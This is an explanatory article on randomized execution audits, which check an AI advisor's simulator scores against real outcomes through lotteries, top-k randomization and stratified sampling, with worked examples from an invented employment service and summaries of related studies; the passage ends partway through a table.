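# Randomized execution audits: checking a simulator's scores for AI advice against real outcomes

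## What a randomized execution audit is

A randomized execution audit is a method for checking a simulator's predictions against real outcomes. It applies where a trained system gives advice about individual cases and a simulator predicts what would happen if someone followed that advice. Organisations use these predictions to grade the system and often to train it further, so errors in the predictions distort both the grades and the training. In an audit, a lottery selects some of the recommendations, staff carry them out, and an analyst compares the outcomes with the simulator's predictions.

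### The missing outcomes

An analyst can score advice by its results, such as whether a job-seeker who follows a plan has work six months later, but can't observe what would have happened if she had acted differently. Statisticians call the results of each action open to a case its *potential outcomes*, and an observer sees only one of them. *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (Laudy, 2026) proposes using a simulator to stand in for the unseen outcomes. It states that, for any one person, an analyst can check the simulator only under the action that the person actually received.

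The gap occurs wherever a system's output decides what happens next. Li, Chu and colleagues (2011) point out in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* that the log for the Yahoo front page records whether a user clicked the displayed article, but has no click data for the articles that weren't shown. Manapat notes in *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models* that the payments company Stripe blocks transactions that look fraudulent, so nobody learns whether the customer would have disputed the charge. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) gives an example from child welfare, where agencies observe some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, only in the cases they chose to investigate.

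Tasks that run inside a computer are an exception. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026), the advice goes to an AI agent, so the researchers could restart the agent from the same point without the advice and see how it did, which is impossible with a person's job search.

A simulator predicts an outcome for every action, including those nobody takes. It may be a hand-built simulation, a model of the environment learned from data, or a language model that plays the part of users or forecasts results. In *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) used a language model to read machine-learning code written by their agents and predict the score it would get, because running each program on real hardware is slow. The researchers split the prediction error into a random part, which averages out over many predictions, and a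 systematic part, which does not. To track the error, they also ran about 10% of the groups of programs and compared the real scores with the predicted ones, which is close to the audit described here.

Inspecting the simulator can reveal only some of its systematic error. *Memphis* (2026) simulated a task that an AI agent had attempted in the real world, then searched the simulated runs for points where the simulator or the grader distorted events. The researchers kept revising until no review found an error that had probably changed the result. All 44 long rides in the simulation still ran late, compared with 4 of 6 in the real attempt. Six rides are too few to estimate the real rate reliably, but reviewing more simulated rides would not have shown whether the simulator's rate was right. The reviews tested whether the simulator followed its own rules, and checking the rates in those rules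 requires evidence from the real world.

### An invented employment service

In this invented example, an employment service handles 10,000 cases a year. An *advisor* (the trained system that recommends an action for each case) drafts five plans for each person, such as a training course or a subsidised placement. A *simulator* (any model that predicts the outcome of an action not yet taken) gives each plan a *simulator score*, *f*. Here *f* is the predicted chance that the person finds a job within six months. The advisor recommends the plan with the highest score.

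*Execution* means carrying out a plan and recording its real outcome, *Y*, which is 1 if the person finds a job in time and 0 if not. The *residual* is *Y* − *f* for the same person and plan. A single residual is almost no evidence of how accurate the simulator is, because even a perfect simulator that gave a score of 0.62 would have a residual of 0.38 when the person finds work and −0.62 when she does not. Residuals therefore need to be averaged over many cases. *Simulator bias* is the mean residual over a stated set of recommendations, and it is negative when the simulator is too optimistic.

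An audit has to state the set because a simulator can be accurate on one mix of plans and badly wrong on another. The mix that matters is the *recommendation distribution*, the cases and actions that the advisor actually produces, which can differ greatly from past practice. *From Average Effects to Targeted Assignment* (2024) used Swiss records to work out what would happen if every unemployed person went to the programme with the highest estimated outcome for them, and the rule sent most people to one programme. An advisor that picks by score may also favour actions that the simulator overrates, as *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) found for agents planning inside language models.

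The last term, *propensity*, written *p*, is the known probability with which a selection procedure picks an action for execution. In a lottery, the propensity is known because the service wrote it down beforehand. If a caseworker chooses by judgement, an analyst has to guess it.

In 2005, Switzerland piloted something close to the invented service, a statistical system that predicted each unemployed person's outcome under every available programme and suggested the best one. *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2007) evaluates the pilot, in which a lottery decided which caseworkers could use the system. Those caseworkers kept full discretion over the choice of programme and largely ignored the suggestions. According to *Targeting Labor Market Programs to Jobseekers Who Need Them Most in Switzerland*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, nearly two-thirds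 of job-seekers had a caseworker who never analysed their report. The trial provided good evidence about what happens when an office offers its staff advice. It provided little evidence about whether the predictions were right, because the lottery determined only who saw a recommendation, not whether anyone carried it out. An execution audit has to randomize the action itself.

### Executing a random fraction, and drawing among the top options

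The invented service starts with a trial phase. A lottery picks 400 of the year's 10,000 cases, and caseworkers carry out the advisor's recommended plan in those cases. They follow their usual practice in the other 9,600. The *audit fraction*, the share of recommendations chosen by lot for execution, is 4%, and every case has the same propensity of 0.04.

The lottery selects people regardless of who they are, so the 400 resemble the 10,000 in every respect, recorded or not, apart from chance differences. Their mean residual therefore estimates the simulator bias over the whole recommendation distribution. Suppose the recommended plans have an average score of 0.60 and 208 of the 400 people, or 52%, find work. The estimated bias is then −0.08, which means the *level* of the scores is too high by eight percentage points.

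Then the service adopts the advisor, and caseworkers follow all its advice. The level is now easy to track, because caseworkers execute a top-ranked plan in every case, but the service no longer sees outcomes for lower-ranked plans. *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in a shop that uses a simulator to order stock. If the shop sells out, the retailer can't tell whether a larger order would have sold too. Refitting the simulator to the shop's own sales does not help, because those data cover only the orders the shop placed.

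The remedy is *top-k randomization*, which draws the executed action at random from the advisor's *k* highest-ranked options. The employment service uses *k* = 2. In 10% of cases, about 1,000 a year, the service flips a coin to choose between the two highest-scoring plans, and it uses the top plan in the rest. Across all cases, the top plan has a propensity of 0.95 (0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1), the runner-up 0.05, and the other three plans zero.

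The coin flip can reveal something that the 400 executions in the trial phase could not. Take the people for whom a subsidised placement scores 0.62 and a training course 0.58, and imagine two ways the world might be:

| Plan | Simulator score | Real chance if both scores are inflated | Real chance if only the placement is inflated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidised placement (ranked first) | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
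| Training course (ranked second) | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.58 |

If both scores are inflated by ten points, the simulator still ranks the plans correctly, and the advisor recommends the better one. If only the placement's score is inflated, the advisor recommends a plan that is six points worse for these people. An audit that executes only top-ranked plans finds a mean residual of −0.10 in both situations, so it cannot distinguish them. The coin flip assigns the two plans to comparable groups of people, which lets the analyst calculate a mean residual for each plan. In the first situation, both residuals are −0.10. In the second, the placement's is −0.10 and the other plan's is 0.00. The difference between the two residuals is the error in the simulated gap, and if that error is larger than the gap and has the opposite sign, the ranking is wrong.

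The random fraction measures errors of level. The draw among top options also measures errors of ranking, but only between the options in the draw, so with *k* = 2 the service learns nothing about a plan that the simulator wrongly ranks fourth. An organisation that has not yet decided to trust an advisor can execute a small random fraction of its advice and change nothing else. One that already follows the advice can measure the level from its usual outcomes, but must sometimes execute a lower-ranked option to compare options. Manapat's talk similarly recommended adding a small amount of randomness to Stripe's live scoring system, so that the company could evaluate its current model and collect unbiased data to train the next one.

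### A/B tests, backtests and off-policy evaluation

An *A/B test* assigns cases at random to one of two policies and compares the average outcomes. It doesn't need a simulator. The trial phase contains an A/B test. If 52% of the 400 find work, compared with 45% of the people under usual practice, then the advice beats usual practice by seven percentage points, even though the simulator overstates the advice's results by eight. Neither finding implies the other, because a simulator's scores can be accurate or inflated whether or not the advice improves on what caseworkers already did.

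Researchers can still use an A/B test to check a simulator. *UserArena* (2026) took a completed A/B test of two ranking policies on a shopping platform, ran the same policies in eight simulators of shoppers, and divided each simulated effect on click-through by the real one. A perfect simulator would score 1. The results ranged from 0.004 to 2.154, and the closest to 1 was 0.713. This is a severe test, but it gives only one number per simulator, and because that number is based on the difference between policies, an error that raises both arms by the same amount cancels out. An audit pairs each score with the real outcome of the same case and action, so the analyst can check whether scores are too high or too low overall and look for the kinds of case where the error is large.

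*Backtesting* compares a simulator's output with past records that its builders set aside. *RehearsalBench* (2026) backtested a simulated bank call centre. It estimated the simulator's statistics from the first six months of 1999, fed the simulator the recorded call times and staff numbers for the rest of the year, and compared simulated waiting times and hang-ups with the real ones. It repeated the comparison at a second bank, and the simulator reproduced the aggregate outcomes at both. Backtests cost little and endanger nobody, and a simulator that fails one is not worth auditing.

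Passing a backtest is weaker evidence when the simulator will be used to score advice. Past records show an action's outcome only where someone chose that action, and *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) stresses that people use private information when they choose. Behncke and colleagues mention that a caseworker may notice a client's motivation, personality and work ethos in an interview. Suppose caseworkers have tended to send their keenest clients on the training course. A simulator fitted to the records will count the effect of those clients' keenness as an effect of the course. The records set aside for the backtest come from the same caseworkers and have the same bias, so the simulator passes, but its predictions will be wrong once the advisor starts sending everyone on the course.

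*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) analyzes this problem formally, with a judge who may know more than the file contains. In that situation, its results give only a range for performance. Getting a single figure requires assuming that selection was as good as random given the recorded facts, and that every kind of case had some chance of being selected. A lottery that includes every case makes both assumptions true by design.

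*Off-policy evaluation* also uses logged decisions, but to estimate how well some other policy would have done. Li and colleagues worked with visits to which Yahoo had shown an article chosen uniformly at random. To evaluate a new algorithm, they kept the visits where it would have picked the article that had been shown, and averaged the clicks. With *K* articles, this keeps about one visit in *K*. More general versions weight each outcome in inverse proportion to its propensity. Li and colleagues offered their method as a replacement for simulators, which they thought were unavoidably biased. An audit keeps the simulator and measures its error, which makes sense when the simulator must go on scoring thousands of plans that no one will execute. Both methods need randomized decisions with recorded propensities, so the service's coin flips would also let an analyst evaluate any new policy that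 chooses between the top two plans.

### Why hand-picked executions do not work

An auditor could try to avoid the inconvenience of a lottery by computing the residuals on recommendations that were carried out anyway, since these are often available. Among the 9,600 cases under usual practice, some caseworkers will happen to choose the plan that the advisor would have recommended. In the Swiss trial, by J-PAL's figures, 12% of 35,390 job-seekers, or roughly 4,200 people, received the programme that the system ranked highest.

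Executing selected recommendations can be useful, but it does not show how accurate the simulator's scores are on average. The method in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) executes a few of the proposals that its simulator rates highest and adds the outcomes to the records from which the simulator predicts. This can improve the simulator's predictions where they matter most, but the residuals from those runs describe only the top-rated proposals and cannot be taken to represent the rest.

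A small invented case shows the damage. Suppose all 10,000 recommended plans score 0.60. Half of the people are keen and have a 70% chance of a job with the recommended plan. The other half are discouraged and have a 34% chance. The true average is 52%, so the scores are eight percentage points too high. The service asks caseworkers to carry out the 400 recommendations they like best. Caseworkers can tell who is keen, which is information the simulator lacks, and they pick 400 keen people. About 280 of them find work, so the mean residual is +0.10 and the service wrongly concludes that the simulator's scores are too low.

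Adjusting for the score would not fix this, because every score is the same. Carrying out 4,000 favourites instead of 400 would only make the service more certain of the wrong answer. A lottery for 400 places among the same 10,000 people would draw about 200 from each half, giving an expected mean residual of −0.08.

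## Why the error must be measured on the advisor's own recommendations

In a year, the employment service's simulator scores 50,000 plans, five for each of 10,000 people, and the advisor recommends 10,000 of them. The scores can be right on average over all 50,000 plans and still be too high for the recommended ones, since a plan may get the highest score because it is good or because its score is too high.

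### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who always choose the option with the highest estimated value will be disappointed on average, even if every estimate is unbiased, because choosing this way favors options whose value was overestimated.

Suppose all five plans would give a person the same 52% chance of a job. The simulator's scores equal 0.52 plus independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The advisor recommends the plan with the highest score, which averages about 0.636. That plan's real chance is still 0.52, so the simulator bias over the recommended plans is −0.116. The other four scores are too low by 0.029 on average, which brings the mean error across all five plans to zero. An auditor who drew plans uniformly from the 50,000 would therefore find a mean residual near zero and pass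 the simulator.

The overestimate grows with the number of options. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reprints Smith and Winkler's table, which gives the overestimate as a multiple of the standard deviation: 0.56 for two options, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. The same calculation gives 2.51 for 100 options. If the advisor drafted 100 plans per person instead of five, the top score would be about 0.251 too high, even though each score would be as accurate as before.

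The general result does not need normal errors or equal plans. Write $f_i$ for the score of plan $i$ and $\mu_i$ for its true value. Let $s$ be the plan with the highest score and $b$ the plan that is truly best. Then

$$f_s - \mu_s \;\ge\; f_s - \mu_b \;\ge\; f_b - \mu_b .$$

The left inequality holds because no plan has a true value above $\mu_b$, and the right one because no plan has a score above $f_s$. The scores do not affect which plan is truly best, so $f_b - \mu_b$ averages zero when the scores are unbiased. Therefore, the overestimate of the selected plan, $f_s - \mu_s$, averages zero or more.

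The overestimate is largest when the plans' true values are equal, because a plan that is clearly better than the rest usually comes top on merit. The table below applies Smith and Winkler's calculation to three plans with evenly spaced real chances, again with a standard deviation of 0.1. It uses the figures from their 2007 correction, because an error in the original simulation made the overestimate appear to shrink much faster than it does as the gaps widen. For a gap of one standard deviation, the original paper gave less than half the correct overestimate.

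| Gap between neighbouring plans' real chances | Average overestimate of the chosen plan | How often the advisor picks the best plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.085 | (all equally good) |
| 0.1 | 0.054 | 73% |
| 0.2 | 0.021 | 92% |
| 0.3 | 0.007 | 98% |

The overestimate is largest when the plans are equally good, but then the advisor cannot choose badly, and the only harm is an inflated forecast. With gaps of 0.1 between plans, the forecast is less inflated, but the advisor picks a worse plan 27% of the time and loses at least ten percentage points each time.

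The size of the overestimate also depends on how the errors are correlated. If the simulator overestimates the local job market, it raises all five of a person's scores together, and an error that all the plans share cannot affect which one comes top. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options, where each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the decision-maker picks it. If the errors always match, the chosen estimate is too high half the time and too low half the time, so it is right on average. If they are always opposite, the decision-maker always picks the estimate that is too high. In the five-plan example, a correlation of 0.5 between the errors would cut the overestimate from 0.116 to about 0.082.

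Real simulators are also likely to misjudge one kind of plan consistently, which is more troublesome. If the simulator overrates subsidised placements by 0.1 for every former clerk, the advisor will send too many clerks to placements, and including more clerks will not average out the error.

Selection happens during training as well as in the choice among five plans. Training an advisor on simulator scores keeps whatever behaviour scores well, including behaviour that scores well because of simulator errors, so even an advisor that drafts a single plan per person can have inflated scores. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) describes the same optimistic bias when someone fits a decision rule to data and then judges the rule on those data, and relates it to overfitting.

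Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy moves each score towards the value expected beforehand, and moves it further when the scores are noisier. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probability distributions would come from, which is a serious difficulty for a simulator. Suppose the scores average 0.52 and the top one is 0.64. If three-quarters of the variance in the scores reflects real differences between plans, the top score's adjusted value is 0.61, but if only a quarter does, it is 0.55. The scores can look identical in both cases, so the service needs real outcomes to know how far to adjust. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies randomized experiments, adds that the best correction depends on the decision-maker's objective, such as an accurate value for the winner or low regret over the choice.

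### Errors weighted by the situations an agent meets

The employment service makes one choice per person. Other advisors act in steps, and each step changes the situation they face next. An advisor might suggest a course in January, for instance, and in March respond to whether the person is still attending. *Memphis* gives a bound for such cases, a version of the *simulation lemma* that Kearns and Singh published in 2002:

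$$\left| J_P(\pi) - J_{\hat{P}}(\pi) \right| \;\le\; R_{\max}\, \mathbb{E}_{P,\pi}\Big[ \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \varepsilon(h_t, a_t) \Big]$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $\pi$ is the agent's policy, the rule by which it picks an action given everything it has seen so far.
- $P$ is the real environment and $\hat{P}$ is the simulator. Each gives probabilities for what happens next.
- $J_P(\pi)$ and $J_{\hat{P}}(\pi)$ are the agent's expected scores in the real environment and in the simulator.
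- $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible score (the lowest is zero).
- $H$ is the number of steps, $h_t$ the history up to step $t$, and $a_t$ the action the agent takes at that point.
- $\varepsilon(h_t, a_t)$ is the simulator's error on that one step: the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $\hat{P}$ give to any event.
- $\mathbb{E}_{P,\pi}$ is an average over the histories and actions that this agent produces in the real environment.

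To prove the bound, we can imagine running the agent in both worlds side by side, with chance events matched as closely as the probabilities allow. While the two runs agree, the agent sees the same things and acts the same way in both. At each step, runs that still agree separate with probability $\varepsilon$. After that, their scores can differ by at most $R_{\max}$, so the gap in expected score is at most $R_{\max}$ times the total probability of separating.

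The employment service has one step and a highest score of 1, so the one-step error is the absolute difference between a plan's real chance and its score *f*. In this case, the lemma means that the simulator bias can't be larger in size than the average absolute error on the recommended plans.

With more steps, the sum depends mostly on the weighting, which is how often the advisor's clients reach each situation. Suppose the simulator is badly wrong about people who quit a course halfway, with a one-step error of 0.5. If 2% of an advisor's clients quit halfway, this error adds 0.01 to the sum. If a new advisor recommends longer courses and 40% of its clients quit halfway, it adds 0.2. A general accuracy figure for the simulator would not reveal this difference, because the simulator is the same in both cases.

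The lemma gives only an upper bound on the size of the gap. The real gap can be far smaller, since one-step errors in opposite directions may cancel, and over many steps the bound can grow too large to be useful. *Memphis* does not estimate its simulator's one-step errors, so the lemma gives no number for that simulator. An execution audit does not need those errors, because the mean residual over a random sample of recommendations directly estimates the gap, $J_P(\pi) - J_{\hat{P}}(\pi)$, including its sign.

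*Memphis* divides the one-step error into three parts, each with a different remedy. It uses *bias* to mean how far the simulator departs from the facts its builders gave it. (This is narrower than simulator bias, the mean residual, which includes the effect of all three parts.) Reviewers can find such departures by reading the simulator's output. *Estimation error* arises in situations the builders observed only a few times. It shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of observations, so halving it takes four times as many. *Coverage error* arises in situations that nobody observed, where the builders had to guess. Only observing those situations reduces it, and none of the checks in *Memphis* measures it.

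The employment service would have all three. Its simulator might misread its table of course fees, rely on a placement success rate from 15 people, or score a plan that no one with a similar background has tried. The trial phase can test even the untried plan, because caseworkers carry out whatever the advisor recommended, whether or not past records contain anything like it.

### A simulated city built from one real attempt

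*Memphis* illustrates how a simulated score can come to depend on guesses. In October 2026 the researchers had GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, manage two workers in Cairo over chat for five shifts, with 7,000 Egyptian pounds to build as many USB desk lamps as possible. They built two. The model caused most of the trouble itself. It found a shop with five suitable phone stands, bought one, and never got the others.

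The researchers used the transcripts to build a simulation of the first two shifts. A language model plays the workers, the shops and the city, and a file of facts limits what it may invent. Facts the workers observed, such as prices at the shops they visited, are the same in every trial. The researchers drew unobserved values from plausible ranges, with new draws for each of five versions of the city.

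In the simulation, Sol delivered an average of 1.0 lamp per trial without help and 9.2 with a one-page hint about where to buy parts and who could wire them. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, averaged 2.2 without the hint and 4.6 with it. Sol's averages come from only five trials each, but the 95% interval for the unaided trials ends at 2.6 lamps and the one for the hinted trials starts at 7.4, so the hint clearly helps Sol inside the simulation.

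The hint may not help as much in Cairo, because it changes what the agent does and therefore which of the simulator's errors affect the score. It steers the agent to a plan in which a technician next to the LED shop wires a whole batch of lamp heads. In the real attempt, that technician wired one. The simulated technician can wire between 8 and 19 a day, depending on the version, a capacity the researchers drew from a range. The technicians who did the wiring in Sol's trials also kept all 20 of their promised times, whereas the real ones had missed 3 of 5. The researchers replayed the hinted trials with technicians late as often as in reality. Delays of 30 to 60 minutes reduced the result by about 0.04 lamps per trial, but two-hour delays on the day of collection reduced it by between 1.2 and 2.3. Without the hint, Sol found the full plan in none of its five trials, so those scores depended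 less on the technicians.

The researchers also tried to measure how much of each trial was based on observations, by sorting the simulator's log entries by the businesses they mentioned. Of the entries that named any business, 67.3% without the hint and 75.1% with it named only the 23 businesses that the workers or the model had actually dealt with. The researchers caution that both figures are too high, because they count mentions rather than decisions and because 59 of the values for those 23 businesses were themselves drawn from ranges. The technician's daily capacity is one of the 59, so the log entries about that technician count as observed even though the capacity was a guess. Opus mentioned unvisited businesses more often than Sol, so more of its score may depend on guesses.

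*Memphis* gives no evidence that its scores predict how an agent would do with real workers. The model made only one real attempt, without the hint, so there is no real result to compare with the 9.2. That attempt had produced no finished lamp after two shifts, which is consistent with the simulated average of 1.0 but also with many other averages.

### Whether cheaper checks could replace execution

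Executing a plan is slow and sometimes expensive. The employment service, for example, waits six months for each outcome. It would be much easier to have a capable AI model examine the simulator and identify which of its errors matter.

In *SIRIS*, Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models can tell when to trust a simulator's recommendation. They used a simulator that predicts the speed of different designs for software that runs language models for many users at once. They made altered copies, each with one changed calculation, and looked for pairs of workloads on which an altered copy recommended the same design. The original simulator agreed with that recommendation on one workload but preferred a different design on the other. The change therefore distorted the predictions for both workloads but affected the decision for only one. A model that always trusts the altered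 copy gets one workload in each pair right, and so does a model that always rejects it, provided it then finds the right alternative.

Thirteen models attempted 29 such pairs three times each, with the altered code and a written specification of the system. GPT-6 Astra got both halves right in 79 of 87 attempts and GPT-6.1 Sol in 65. The other 11 models each did so in fewer than half. About a quarter of the responses that identified the flaw still chose the wrong design. Astra identified the flaw in all 174 of its responses but chose the wrong design in eight, seven of them because it rejected a sound recommendation. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol to inspect the code first made it more likely to reject recommendations, including sound ones. It solved 59 of the 87 problems with a wrong recommendation, up from 34, but only 60 of the 87 with a right one, down from 76.

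Astra's result is impressive, and a service with access to such a model should use it to look for faults in the simulator's code. However, the test favoured inspection, because Hwang and colleagues chose flaws that a reader could detect by comparing the code with the specification, and another simulator supplied the correct answers. The Swiss labour market, like any other, has no specification that a reviewer could use to check whether a placement gives a former clerk a 62% chance of a job.

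Checking whether a system agrees with itself, or with another model, is easier still. Khedar, Malhotra and Karn (2026), in *Augur*, compared this kind of agreement with accuracy on real outcomes. Their system reads about a planned product or policy change, simulates the reactions of the people affected, and recommends one of five actions, such as shipping the change or delaying it. They tested it on 50 real decisions with known outcomes, ten for each action, so guessing would score 20%. They trained smaller models to imitate a larger "teacher" model. Over successive rounds, agreement with the teacher rose from 1 in 10 archived cases to 7 in 10, while accuracy on the 50 real decisions barely changed. The teacher agreed with itself in all ten cases but was still often wrong about outcomes.

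Realistic simulated reactions did not guarantee good advice either. For 16 of the decisions, the researchers had four models compare the simulated reactions with the public's real ones. Depending on the model judging, the simulation had anticipated between 67% and 90% of the concerns people raised. Yet the complete system, in three configurations, chose the right action only 40%, 36% and 14% of the time. It recommended softening the change in 62% to 80% of cases, although that was the right answer in only 20%. A more controlled test gave models the title of each decision either with or without the simulated reactions. Adding the reactions raised accuracy by 5.5 percentage points on average. The researchers had set a threshold of 6 points in advance for saying that the simulation helps, so they reported a null result.

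The *Augur* results warrant some caution because they cover only fifty cases, and the authors assigned the labels themselves with help from Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models they tested. The labels record what happened to each change, not what would have been best. The complete system's low scores may also be partly due to its prompt, since in a separate test a clearer definition of the five actions raised the accuracy of three leading models by 24 to 34 points. These limitations don't make agreement a valid measure of accuracy, and the gap between plausible reactions and correct verdicts suggests that how lifelike a simulator seems is a poor guide to its accuracy.

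Rerunning the simulator removes only part of the overestimate. Suppose the simulator's error in the five-plan example has two parts. One varies from run to run, with a standard deviation of 0.06. The other varies between plans, with a standard deviation of 0.08, but is the same for a given plan in every run. Because variances add, the total standard deviation is 0.1. If the service picks the top plan from one run and then scores it again in fresh runs, the average overestimate falls from 0.116 to about 0.074. More reruns won't lower it further, because they repeat the fixed errors that helped the plan come top.

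A second simulator, built from different data, does not necessarily solve that problem. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) proves this by constructing a case in which separately fitted models nearly agree on how much a policy is worth, but the promised value stays too high by an amount that does not shrink towards zero. Models can share an error for many reasons, including shared assumptions about how the world works, and agreement between them can't reveal it.

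These checks are worth doing before an audit, because a simulator that fails them needs repair first. Even if the simulator passes, the service has to carry out some of its recommended plans to estimate how far their scores are from real results.

### Plans the advisor never recommends

The error measured on the advisor's recommendations is a poor guide to the simulator's error on other plans. In the five-plan example, an audit of the recommended plans finds a mean residual of −0.116. If the service assumes this error applies to every plan and subtracts 0.116 from all 50,000 scores, the scores of the recommended plans become right on average. But the simulator had been underrating the other 40,000 plans by 0.029, so their scores are now too low by 0.145.

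Underrated plans are harder to find than overrated ones. If the simulator scores an apprenticeship at 0.45 when its real chance of success is 0.65, the advisor ranks it near the bottom and never recommends it. The simulator can then look accurate in the audit while the best plan goes unused, even if the service chooses randomly between the top two plans. An untried plan's score can also become less accurate for years without anyone noticing.

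The error estimate applies only to the advisor and simulator it was measured on. If the service retrains the advisor so that it recommends twice as many training courses, the old mean residual describes a mix of plans that it no longer recommends, even if the simulator is unchanged. *Memphis* makes the same point about training an agent in its simulated city. As the agent changes, it reaches situations that the original attempt never covered, and someone has to go back to the real city.

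## Choosing what to randomize

A lottery gives the employment service information only about the choices that the lottery varies, so the service has to decide what it wants to learn before designing one.

### The unit and the target

The *unit* of a lottery is whatever gets one draw, which could be a case, a series of visits or a whole office. Drawing case by case gives the most draws, but the analysis is only sound if one case's draw does not affect another's outcome. Card payments don't meet this condition, because a fraudster whose card fails may try it ten times in a row. Manapat therefore recommends one draw per payment session, after which Stripe allows or blocks every attempt in that session. If a job-seeker comes back for new advice three times in a year, one draw should cover all three visits.

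People can also affect each other's outcomes by competing for the same places. Lecuyer, Lockerman and colleagues describe this problem in *Harvesting Randomness to Optimize Distributed Systems*, using software that sends each web request to one of two servers. Using logs of randomly routed requests, they estimated that sending everything to the faster server would give an average response time of 0.31 seconds. When they tried it, the extra load slowed that server and the average was 0.70 seconds. They suggest randomizing each server's share of traffic over a longer stretch of requests, so the logs include periods of heavy load.

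The employment service would face the same difficulty if the advisor sent half its clients to a course with 30 seats. A trial that executes 4% of recommendations measures the scores' accuracy only when few people follow the advice. To learn what happens when everyone follows it, the service could randomly select offices instead of people and have each selected office follow every recommendation. But 20 offices provide only 20 random draws, however many clients they have.

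The service must also decide whether to measure errors of level, errors of ranking or errors for a subgroup. *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons* (2019) describes a ranking check for a recommender system. On a small percentage of queries, the system picks two relevant items at random, places them second and third on the page in random order, and records which one the user clicks. Each item is equally likely to get the higher place, so neither has an advantage.

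Estimating the simulator's error for a subgroup requires enough executions within that subgroup. Suppose people over 60 make up 5% of cases. A simple 4% lottery would pick about 20 of them, and the mean residual of so few people would typically be off by about 0.11 through chance alone. If the service reserved 100 of its 400 executions for this group, the typical error would fall to 0.05. That would leave 300 executions for the other 9,500 people, so the typical error of the overall estimate, with both groups weighted by their real shares, would rise from 0.025 to about 0.028. This small loss of precision is worth accepting if the service has a reason to worry about older clients, but it has to choose the group before the draw.

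### Even and uneven lotteries

The simplest lottery gives every case an independent 4% chance of selection. It suits a service whose clients arrive throughout the year, although the number selected will usually vary by about 20 either side of 400.

A stratified lottery sorts cases into groups, called strata, such as bands of the simulator score, and draws a set number from each. If each band's share of the 400 executions matches its share of the cases, every case still has a propensity of 0.04, but the sample can't contain too many high scores by chance.

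*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested such designs on AI responses that people had already judged. An automatic judge scored every response, much as a simulator scores every plan, and each design could look up the human judgments for only a quarter of the responses. In eight comparisons of human preferences, sampling without score bands had a mean squared error 7% to 62% higher than sampling from ten bands with proportional quotas.

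The gain from bands should be smaller in an execution audit, which averages residuals, because subtracting the score already removes much of the variation that the bands would control. Liu and colleagues found the same overlap after using ten bands to choose their sample, when even the best linear correction based on the scores removed only another 1% to 5% of the error. In an audit, bands help most when the simulator's bias differs between them, for instance if scores of 0.5 are accurate but scores of 0.8 are much too optimistic.

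Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) proved in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* that proportional bands never make this kind of estimate less precise in large samples. In small samples, using too many bands can increase the error. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, 100 human judgments had to cover 40 bands, 30 of which got only two each, and using half as many bands gave a lower error.

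The service could also make some cases more likely to be drawn than others. The classical rule is Neyman allocation, which *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) summarizes as taking more samples from strata with more variable outcomes. For an audit, a case's ideal chance of being drawn is proportional to the typical size of its residual (the square root of the residual's expected square), as Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) explain in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*. Nobody knows those sizes in advance, so in *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) substitute a measure of the model's uncertainty and scale it to fit the budget. If the measure is the same for every case, every case has the same chance of being drawn, as in the simple lottery.

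For yes-or-no outcomes such as finding a job, ideal quotas are often only slightly better than proportional ones. If a score *f* is right, the residual has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, which is 0.49 at a score of 0.6 and 0.30 at 0.9. If half the recommended plans score 0.6 and half score 0.9, the ideal quotas would reduce the variance of the estimated bias by only about 5% compared with proportional ones.

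More extreme scores increase both the possible gain and the risk. Suppose half the plans score 0.6 and half score 0.98. The rule would assign 311 of the 400 executions to the first half and only 89 to the second, because outcomes in the second half should be almost certain. This cuts the variance by 24% if the scores are right, but raises it by 45% if the plans scored at 0.98 really succeed 60% of the time, because the rule then takes too few samples from the group with the wrong scores.

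When Liu and colleagues set quotas by the automatic judge's uncertainty, the error fell for 13 of 19 question-answering systems and rose for the other six. The effects ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the judge was almost certain about the highest-scoring answers, so the rule cut their quota from 25 to 5, although people had approved only 77% of them. Making the judge's probabilities more extreme increased the error in 26 of 27 configurations.

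Li, Zrnic and Candès reduce this danger by mixing the uneven propensities with a uniform one. They choose the mix by estimating the size of the residuals in different kinds of case. With an equal mix and an audit fraction of 4%, no case would have a propensity below 0.02. Liu and colleagues adapted this method to the question-answering data. It did better than uniform sampling in the same procedure for 18 of the 19 systems, but better than simple proportional bands for only four. A first audit should therefore use proportional bands, since the service has no evidence yet that its simulator's uncertainty estimates predict its errors.

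### Drawing among the top options

Once the service follows the advisor in every case, it sets aside 1,000 cases a year for top-*k* randomization. The table gives the expected number of executions at each rank for three ways of drawing the plan.

| Advisor's rank | Coin flip between the top two | Uniform draw over five | Draw weighted towards high scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 200 | 550 |
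| 2 | 500 | 200 | 250 |
| 3 | 0 | 200 | 130 |
| 4 | 0 | 200 | 50 |
| 5 | 0 | 200 | 20 |

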